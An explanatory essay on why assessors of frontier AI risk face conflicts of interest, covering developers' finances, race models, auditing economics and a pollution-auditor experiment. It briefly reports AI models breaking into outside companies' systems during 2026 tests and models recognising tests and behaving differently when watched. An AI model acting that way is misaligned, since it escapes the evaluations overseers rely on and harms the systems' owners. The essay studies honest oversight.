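# Incentives for honest evaluation of AI risk when money and careers depend on AI development

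## Who assesses AI risk and what each assessor stands to gain or lose

A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train and release the most capable artificial intelligence models. Before a developer releases a new model, people test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks, or working for long stretches outside human control. An assessor is anyone, inside or outside the company, who judges how dangerous a model is. Most assessors draw a salary from a developer, sell it a service, or need its permission to see the model, so they have a conflict of interest, meaning that they stand to gain or lose from the conclusion they reach. Many people in this position still report the truth. Some assessors lose money or standing when they find a danger, while others gain funding or influence.

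### One release decision, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone without training in biology to engineer a pathogen.

Abilities such as skill in virology emerge in a model during training, and staff discover them by testing, so someone has to decide when to test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a single round of tests before release as less sophisticated than tests at intervals, such as whenever a model in training surpasses the previous best.

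In capability tests, testers cannot let anyone make the pathogen, so they use proxies such as sets of questions, long sessions in which a biologist tries to extract help, or studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out an ability with better prompts, extra training or added software tools. Testers must judge how much elicitation to do, which people to compare the model with, how long to give them, and whether to pay them to do well. The AI Security Institute conceded that its methods had "a long way to go" before they would reveal what a determined user could achieve.

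Next, staff compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer makes that promise in its safety framework, a published policy on which abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Ideally the framework specifies in advance which scores cross the threshold. The AI Security Institute described that as a longer-term goal for its own tests. If the scores aren't specified, a person must decide whether, say, 60 percent on a set of virology questions means the model would give a novice real help. That judgment can also determine whether anyone gathers better evidence. Under the institute's scheme, automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. Only a worrying result leads to expert work, which can take several weeks more, so a false negative in the automated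 tests ends the inquiry.

If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output, and testers try to break them. If a safeguard holds, it may be strong, or the testers may have had too little skill or time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual process as tests, fixes, more tests, and then a decision. Somebody decides when to end this cycle, and whether the last fix removed the underlying weakness or only blocked the attack that exposed it.

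Executives then sign off, weighing the remaining risk against the product's value. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. At release, the developer chooses who gets the model and with which safeguards, and usually publishes a system card, its own report on the tests, risks and safeguards. The developer also decides how much of its method to describe in the card, and NPR found that details can be scant.

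### The assessors and their positions

| Assessor | Who pays | Who grants access to the model | What an unwelcome finding could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | The developer, in salary and shares | The developer | A late product, goodwill at work, share value |
| Executives and board | The developer; founders also hold large stakes | They control it themselves | Revenue, investors' patience, ground lost to rivals |
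| Third-party evaluators | Donors, grant-makers or the developer | The developer | The next invitation |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The developer's cooperation, or their own government's favour |
| Academics | Universities and grant-makers, at times developers | Anyone, for a released model; the developer, for more | Research access, a future job |
| Insurers | Policyholders | The developer that applies for cover | A customer, though a missed danger costs them the claim |

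AI developers have the strongest conflict of interest in assessing their own systems, and they are also the best informed about them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) argues that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, and that companies face a conflict of interest whether they design a test, run it or interpret it. It adds that these tasks overlap, because interpreting a result accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. A developer therefore keeps much of its influence if an outsider only interprets the results.

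Anthropic has tried to partly separate control of the company from financial interest in it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that interpretation is right, the directors are insulated from financial interests only as long as founders and employees with shares allow it.

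Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety work. Even those that take no fees can have something to lose. According to NPR, the nonprofit METR disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, though it takes no other payment from them. Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as assessors with employee-like access, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools.

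Most of this does not apply to government institutes. The main ones are the British institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Thurnherr and colleagues list independence and access to classified information as advantages of such bodies, and cost and slow recruitment of specialists as disadvantages. The institutes are independent of developers but still answer to a minister or a president. CAISI is part of an administration that in autumn 2026 unveiled a document signed by the heads of the major AI companies. According to NPR, the document signalled no regulation for now.

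Insurers lose money when they underestimate a danger, which gives them a reason to assess it honestly. That incentive weakens for the largest harms, where a claim could exceed everything the insurer owns. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that insurers also have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic risk, which leaves them with little information to set prices.

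Freedman and Hadfield's own incentives matter too. They argue for a bill that would create a market for independent verification, which would bring evaluators business, and Freedman runs a nonprofit, Fathom, that has pushed for such legislation. A government institute can expect a larger budget when ministers are worried, an academic gets more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one, and a developer may like the reputation for power that a frightening model brings. These incentives don't make anyone's arguments wrong, just as a salary from OpenAI doesn't make a reassuring test result wrong.

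### The size of the stakes

Anthropic's figures come mostly from public filings. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, the largest stock-market debut on record. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reported that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put the total raised at about $119.5 billion, including extra shares and a private placement. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in one month.

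Anthropic has already promised much of the money. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, counted around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and thezvi puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic still has to pay these bills if it doesn't release a model.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. In March 2026, it announced a valuation of $852 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the higher November figure of $1.25 trillion to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and reports that OpenAI declined to comment. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) also found no written company statement. EconoTimes put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and Anthropic's at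 $17 billion.

If postponing a model delayed one month of growth like Anthropic's October by a month, the company would forgo a twelfth of $10 billion, or roughly $0.8 billion. This estimate generously assumes that a single model drives the growth, but the loss would be larger if the delay let a rival take customers permanently. Public shareholders add further pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* anticipated that analysts could call a cautious company slow and too safe when a competitor releases first.

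Commercial interest gives developers a reason to avoid disasters. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at its own or any other company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. But the gain from an early release comes soon and goes to one company, while any loss from an accident would come later and fall partly on competitors and on people who own no shares.

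### Vesting and the date of a sale

Employees of AI developers have a financial stake in their company's valuation. A developer typically promises new employees shares that vest, meaning they are handed over on a schedule, often over four years. Employees who resign or lose their jobs before the schedule ends normally forfeit their unvested shares. A safety researcher who expects a finding to cause a conflict with management therefore stands to lose money if the conflict ends their employment.

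Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no public market and staff mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in 2026, according to one unnamed person cited in a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The same report describes an earlier sale at Anthropic in which staff sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after the listing. Those who waited had a large financial stake in what the public heard about the company before the listing.

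Anthropic's employees remain exposed to its share price after the listing. The company let them sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and will let them sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. From then on they must fix the number of shares, the price and the date well ahead, many of them 60 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule stops a tester who has just seen a bad result from selling before the public learns of it, so the tester bears the loss when the public does learn. The share price was roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, according to EconoTimes, so an employee with 100,000 shares would have been $2.8 million richer on paper. The founders have far more at stake, as each would keep a stake worth more than $17 billion, according to Head Topics' *What to know before Anthropic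 goes public*, a copy of an ABC News story.

Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which weakens their personal financial motive. Those who care how much the charity receives may still want the shares to gain value.

### Four ways an interest can bend an assessment

The choice of tests comes first, because a test that is never run produces no result to explain away. Short time limits have the same effect. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, after already narrowing its plan, and that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, 20 is often the minimum. The episode does not reveal a motive, since either haste or a wish to avoid unwelcome results would explain the short testing period.

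Assessors have more room for bias when they interpret results. A tester can dismiss a dangerous answer as a fluke, blame a faulty test, or reinterpret the threshold as more demanding. An assessor who wants to find danger can highlight one striking transcript among a hundred dull ones.

Developers can also influence risk assessment by choosing what to publish. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out in 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is too strong for OpenAI's case, since the victim, Hugging Face, had noticed suspicious activity itself. It fits Anthropic's case better, because the company found three intrusions in its own old records and disclosed them against its immediate interest. Developers also write for several audiences. Companies that sell shares commonly list risks at length,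 and Anthropic's share filing gives 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. After a close reading, thezvi still concluded that the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot".

A developer can choose its assessor. It can invite back those who were easy to work with. It can also shop for assessors by asking several, or running several tests, and using only the most favourable result. The selection may then be misleading even if every report is honest.

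An assessor's interests can distort a report through deliberate deception, in which the assessor believes the model is dangerous and reports otherwise, or through motivated reasoning, in which the assessor interprets the evidence to suit an interest without intending to deceive. If a model solves seven of ten laboratory problems, a deceiver deletes the result. A motivated reasoner checks whether three of the problems had leaked into the training data, finds that they might have, and drops them. The check is reasonable, but nobody would have made it if the model had solved only two. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous can likewise search for flaws only in the reassuring tests. Penalties for false statements deter deceivers but do little about motivated reasoners, who have made none. Rules fixed before the results come in are more likely to limit motivated reasoning.

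### Why AI risk is easier to bend than a pollution reading

Thurnherr and colleagues argue that the harm from a conflict of interest depends partly on whether an outsider can verify the evaluation. When an inspector measures the smoke from a factory chimney, for example, a second, independent inspector can measure the same chimney a few days later. This repeat measurement is called a back-check, and a large gap between the two readings is good evidence that somebody erred or lied.

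Outsiders can check parts of an AI assessment by rerunning a question set on a released model and comparing scores. They cannot easily check the step from score to risk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings in which testers obtained them. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

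Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does little to show which assessor is right. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe from a given model at 1 in 100 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A year without catastrophe is 99 percent likely on the first estimate and 99.99 percent likely on the second, so it barely favours the lower estimate. It would take about 70 such years to halve the odds of the higher estimate against the lower one, and developers replace their models within months. Accidents are more informative, because a break-in can prove that an assessor was too confident in a safeguard. A year without an accident seldom proves that an assessor was too worried, unless that assessor had predicted one by a specific date.

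## What formal models predict about races and paid assessors

Waiting to see whether accidents happen seldom shows which assessor was right, so some researchers have studied the incentives with formal models. The players in these models have fixed aims and choose whatever serves them best, and the researcher works out what follows. The researcher can identify the conditions under which a developer gains by cutting corners on safety, some of which a law or a contract could change, but can't prove from the model that a real developer does so. Models of technology races treat each developer as a single decision-maker who gives up safety to gain speed. Models of auditing and credit rating cover an outside assessor whose income depends on the company being assessed.

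### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

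Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A developer that distrusts what its rivals would do with a powerful AI has a high e even if it cares little about money.

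The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability is the easiest to derive. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap D and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by making up the gap with skimped precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which gives the second team s(1 − e) on average. It therefore holds back as long as

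s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The paper states the result D/e without these steps, but they follow from its payoffs. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

If the leader is ahead by D = 0.2 and enmity is e = 0.5, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake. That leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with safety, and so an expected payoff, of just under 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for holding back. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2. If enmity rises to e = 1 and both teams' capabilities stay the same, the leader's maximum safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

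Even these figures are optimistic, because Armstrong and colleagues used the highest stable safety level for the leader. In the example with e = 0.5, any level between 0.2 and 0.4 is stable, because a second team that skimps more on safety forces the leader to skimp too.

The overall risk is calculated with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race more than corner-cutting does. At µ = 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

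| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, more teams raise the risk because they shrink the average gap between the best two, and a smaller lead leaves less room for safety precautions. With n teams the average gap is µ/(n + 1), which at µ = 2 is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. More teams also raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team bears the extra risk from skimping on safety only if it wins, and with five teams that happens a fifth of the time, so skimping harms it less. However, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because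 only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

In this model, teams take more risk overall when they know how far along their rivals are. A team without that knowledge has to guess how much safety to cut, and a small cut seldom changes who wins. When two teams know they are nearly level, a small cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to respond to the other's cuts with its own. Teams that know they are far ahead are more careful, but not by enough to offset the extra risk taken in close races.

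A published capability test shows the public how dangerous a model may be and also shows rivals how far behind they are. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, an honest and detailed report could therefore make the race worse.

Later work gives a reason to doubt that this applies to AI companies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and varied how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. When capabilities were revealed, states that turned out to be far apart competed less, but those close together drastically reduced safety. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities was less risky than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. In the 2013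 model the highest score always wins, however small the margin, which is as decisive as a race can be. A market in which several developers can sell good models at once is less decisive, so publishing test results probably does less harm there than the older model implies. The 2024 paper also notes, citing earlier research, that overestimating a competitor may lead an actor to put too much into performance and so raise the risk.

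### When better safety methods invite more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) identifies conditions under which inventing better safeguards makes a race more dangerous. In its model, two states compete to deploy a technology. In each period a state can deploy or wait, and its knowledge may grow in the meantime. Once it has fully mastered the technology, deployment carries no risk. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, a weaker version it understands better. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

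The November 2022 draft contains a worked example in which enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5 percent chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version once they are level. If it is between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

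If engineers now reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 18 to 16 percent, the leader gives up a version with a 5 percent risk for one with a 16 percent risk, and the laggard starts deploying too. The race is then more likely to end in disaster than before the improvement. The paper's term for this is risk compensation, as when a driver gets better brakes and goes faster. Improvements below 16 percent do reduce the total risk, because both states are already as reckless as they can be. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high.

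An assessor of AI models could trigger risk compensation without making any mistake. If a developer has offered a model only to selected customers, and an evaluator correctly reports that a new safeguard stops most misuse, the developer may release the model to everyone, and total harm could rise. Stafford and colleagues caution that they don't consider sharing safety research harmful in general, and suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share an improvement until it is large.

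*Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from the 2013 paper on close races. In its model, when competitors are highly adversarial and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard stays out, and the race becomes riskier if the laggard catches up. So the models don't support a general rule that a clear lead is safe, although developers sometimes argue that they need such a lead to be careful.

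### How customers and courts could reward caution

In the race models, the only benefit a developer gets from safety is a lower chance of disaster. Companies in most industries have other reasons to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the usual economic ones. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe avoid it or pay less for it, a bad record damages a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can impose further costs. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

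In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, liability can cut the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent even if the developers remain just as hostile to each other. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, but a winner that causes a disaster pays a penalty worth half the prize, the leader can choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4, because the second team would gain nothing by overtaking it. To overtake, the second team would have to accept safety of just under 0.6, which would bring it about 0.6 from success minus 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in expected penalties, or 0.4 in all. Holding back and letting the leader win is also worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

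The reply to the race models is serious, but Askell and colleagues doubted that existing incentives for safety were strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers may misjudge it themselves. Many of the people a model could harm never bought it. The largest harms could also exceed what the developer can pay, so penalties deter catastrophes much less effectively than ordinary accidents. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion.

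They also questioned how much being first is worth. Companies that enter later can copy the pioneer's research, learn from the market's reaction, and know more about the coming regulation. If those advantages outweigh a head start, companies have much less reason to race. They said they analyzed only pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They added that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they too had an interest in the subject, though finding that developers' incentives are too weak does little to promote an AI company.

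### What the race models leave out

The race models fit AI worst in assuming that everyone knows the risk. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level, s, and knows the chance of disaster it is accepting. A real developer has to ask an assessor, and pressure from the race can bias the assessment as well as weaken the precautions. A company might spend what it believes is enough for s = 0.9 and get s = 0.6 because nobody wanted to run the tests that would have exposed the difference. In the worked example, though, both teams know that the risk is 60 percent and go ahead anyway, so even perfectly honest assessment would not stop that race by itself. It would help only if somebody used the results to change the payoffs, such as a court awarding damages or a regulator withholding permission.

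A race with a single finish line is also a poor description of the industry. Askell and colleagues considered it speculative that AI development has a definite endpoint, and thought it might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Developers who expect to keep competing can punish a rival who breaks a safety agreement, which they can't do if the race ends with the first win. Developers other than the winner can also cause disasters, and competition can continue after one. The AI models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests, and their developers kept competing afterwards.

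Not every precaution slows development. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and sells better. Safety and speed conflict most over work that customers never see, such as weeks of testing for rare and extreme dangers, and assessors do most of that work.

### An assessor who wants the next contract

Financial auditing has long had a version of the assessor's problem, because a company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its books. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this definition among the two most cited in the field. The probability is the chance of finding a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. An auditor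 who finds 60 percent of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Better tests that find 90 percent would raise it to 0.45, while reporting every breach found would raise it to 0.6 without better tests.

Expected future fees make an auditor less likely to report a client's problems. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains how DeAngelo derived this in a companion paper. She assumed that auditing the same client gets cheaper with experience. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below their cost in the first year and expect to earn the money back later. The auditor would lose those later earnings if the client left early, so the client can use the threat of leaving, even unspoken, as pressure.

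In a hypothetical example, an evaluator makes a profit of $0.5 million a year from a developer and normally has a 90 percent chance of renewal each year. Once renewed, the contract lasts ten years on average, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The evaluator then finds a serious fault. If it keeps quiet, its chance of renewal stays at 90 percent, so it can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 more years, worth $4.5 million. If it reports the fault, its chance of renewal this year falls to 40 percent, so it can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 more years, worth $2 million. Reporting the fault therefore costs the evaluator $2.5 million in expected profit, five times its yearly profit, even though the developer has made no threats.

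Other clients give the evaluator a reason to report faults, because they may leave if they learn that it hid one. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent and each other client is also worth $4.5 million, an evaluator with three other clients has an expected loss of 0.05 × $13.5 million, or about $0.7 million, and silence still pays. With twenty other clients, the expected loss rises to $4.5 million, which is more than the evaluator gains by staying silent. The break-even point is just over eleven other clients. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because their other clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

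Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced. They wrote that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning effect in auditing, and they found the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. A firm with much to lose has a reason to report the breaches it finds, but that doesn't mean it will look harder for them.

Some evidence also suggests that auditors don't always treat important clients more gently. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how a client's size affected the reports of individual audit offices. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profits between years. The study attributed this to auditors protecting their reputations,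 since a large client's collapse attracts more attention. In the invented example, this corresponds to a higher chance of exposure.

### Choosing the best of several honest results

A developer can get a misleading assessment even if no assessor gives in to pressure. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, shows how this can happen in a model of credit ratings. Each rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, with some random error. The seller sees the forecasts and decides which to publish. If it publishes only the highest, buyers see a forecast that is too high on average.

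If errors are normally distributed, choosing the best of three equally noisy results shifts the score by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations in the developer's favor, and choosing the best of five shifts it by about 1.16. Suppose a model's true score on a test of dangerous biological skill is 50 points, a single measurement has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developer must add safeguards if the score is 45 or above. The developer benefits from the lowest result, which averages about 41.5 with three measurements and 38.4 with five. The chance of getting at least one score below 45 is 31 percent with one measurement, 67 percent with three, and 84 percent with five.

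Someone who wants to raise the alarm can do the same with the highest result. The highest of five measurements of this model averages 61.6.

The noise matters as much as the number of attempts. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, the lowest of five measurements would fall below 45 only about 3 percent of the time. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings inflation appeared when it did. Agencies rated simple assets almost identically, so sellers published every rating, because more information reassured buyers and raised the price. Once assets became complex enough for ratings to differ, shopping for ratings became profitable. It also gave sellers a reason to design more complex assets, so they would have a wider choice of ratings. The best-known case is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and researchers have since described similar selective testing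 on AI leaderboards.

According to the CEPR summary, shopping and pressure on the assessor can each bias ratings without the other. Shopping would continue if a public body paid the evaluators but developers still chose which reports to publish. If developers had to publish every report but still hired the evaluators, the evaluators would still want to be hired again.

A reader who knows that the developer took the lowest of three measurements can correct for it by adding 8.5 points. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping affects prices only when buyers are unaware of it. But awareness alone isn't enough, because a reader who doesn't know whether there were two attempts or twenty can't tell how much to add. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt in AI testing, since a developer may try several prompts, software tools and scoring rules before settling on an official run, without thinking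 of this as shopping.

### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that sceptical readers can force the disclosure of bad news. For example, five developers might each have measured the chance that their model causes a serious accident. Readers know that the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, but not which developer has which value. Each developer may publish its measurement or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

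If all five developers stay silent, readers assume the average, 3 percent. The developers at 1 and 2 percent then gain by publishing. Readers now know that the silent ones average 4 percent, so the developer at 3 percent publishes as well. That leaves an average of 4.5 percent, and the developer at 4 percent publishes. Only the developer of the most dangerous model stays silent, and readers can infer its 5 percent figure without a report or a law requiring one. If the argument held for AI, readers could treat every test missing from a system card as an admission of a bad result.

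Voluntary disclosure fails when readers can't verify what developers publish. A developer whose model carries a 5 percent risk can then claim 1 percent without being caught. Readers have no reason to believe anyone who claims 1 percent, so a developer whose model really is that safe gains nothing by saying so, and readers can no longer tell safer models from riskier ones by which developers stay silent. Outside verification catches false statements and also gives honest developers something to gain from publishing, which makes the silence of others informative.

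The argument also fails if readers don't know whether a measurement exists. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. Silence may then mean a bad result or no result. Readers who work it out correctly will put the silent group's average risk at about 3.4 percent, so developers who measured 4 or 5 percent can look safer by staying silent, while those who measured 3 percent or less still publish. Anyone who read only the published results would greatly underestimate the risk. A rule that requires developers to announce a test before running it would prevent this, even if publishing the results stayed voluntary.

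Developers can also have good reasons to withhold information about AI risk. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one, and a full description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. As long as readers can't tell whether a developer left out details to prevent misuse or to hide problems, they can't safely infer either motive from a short system card.

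The models of paid assessment fit AI least well where they rely on the truth coming out. In the invented example, a 5 percent chance of exposure meant that about eleven other clients were enough to keep an evaluator honest. But an understated risk of catastrophe may never come to light. If the chance of exposure were 0.5 percent, the evaluator would need more than a hundred other clients. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so no AI evaluator resembles DeAngelo's large audit firm with many small clients. Her model also assumes that the assessor knows about a fault and decides whether to report it. An evaluator who reads the evidence in its own favour, or who accepts too few days of testing, may never reach that decision, because its interest has already made it less likely to find the fault.

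The arithmetic of shopping assumes that errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. Evaluators who use similar question sets and prompts will make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the bias from choosing the most favorable of five scores falls by half, from 1.16 to 0.58 standard deviations. But the mistakes they share don't cancel out, even if the developer publishes every score. Testers who draw out too little of a model's ability will all score it too low, and choosing the lowest score adds to that error.

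## Experiments on assessors who are paid by one side

The auditor in DeAngelo's model finds a fault and then decides whether to report it. Experiments can test that decision, and also whether a stake in the outcome changes what an assessor finds. Researchers assign people at random to a payer or a side, so differences between the groups can't come from the kinds of people who choose each employer. The best-known experiments involved factory pollution, sex offenders, a traffic accident and jars of coins.

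### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to choose and pay a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution from the factory's chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included some common safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, far less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably never took them.

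Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement in 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. For two years, 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average price in the other group and enough to cover the real cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to recheck a random fifth of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

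Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories that chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors that this might happen. In both groups, the researchers could then compare the auditor's reading with the college's reading of the same pollutant at the same factory.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
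| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The 5 percent is calculated from Duflo and colleagues' unrounded figures by subtracting an estimated drop of 23.4 percentage points from 28.8 percent. "Just under" the limit means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

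The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks were widely spread, and 59 percent of them were above the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. If the cluster had come from factories saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring, even when an honest reading would have pleased the client more.

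Assigned auditors still reported too many narrow passes, but they were far more truthful, and not because better auditors had joined the scheme. Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When the researchers compared reports by the same firm, those on factories they had assigned to it were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

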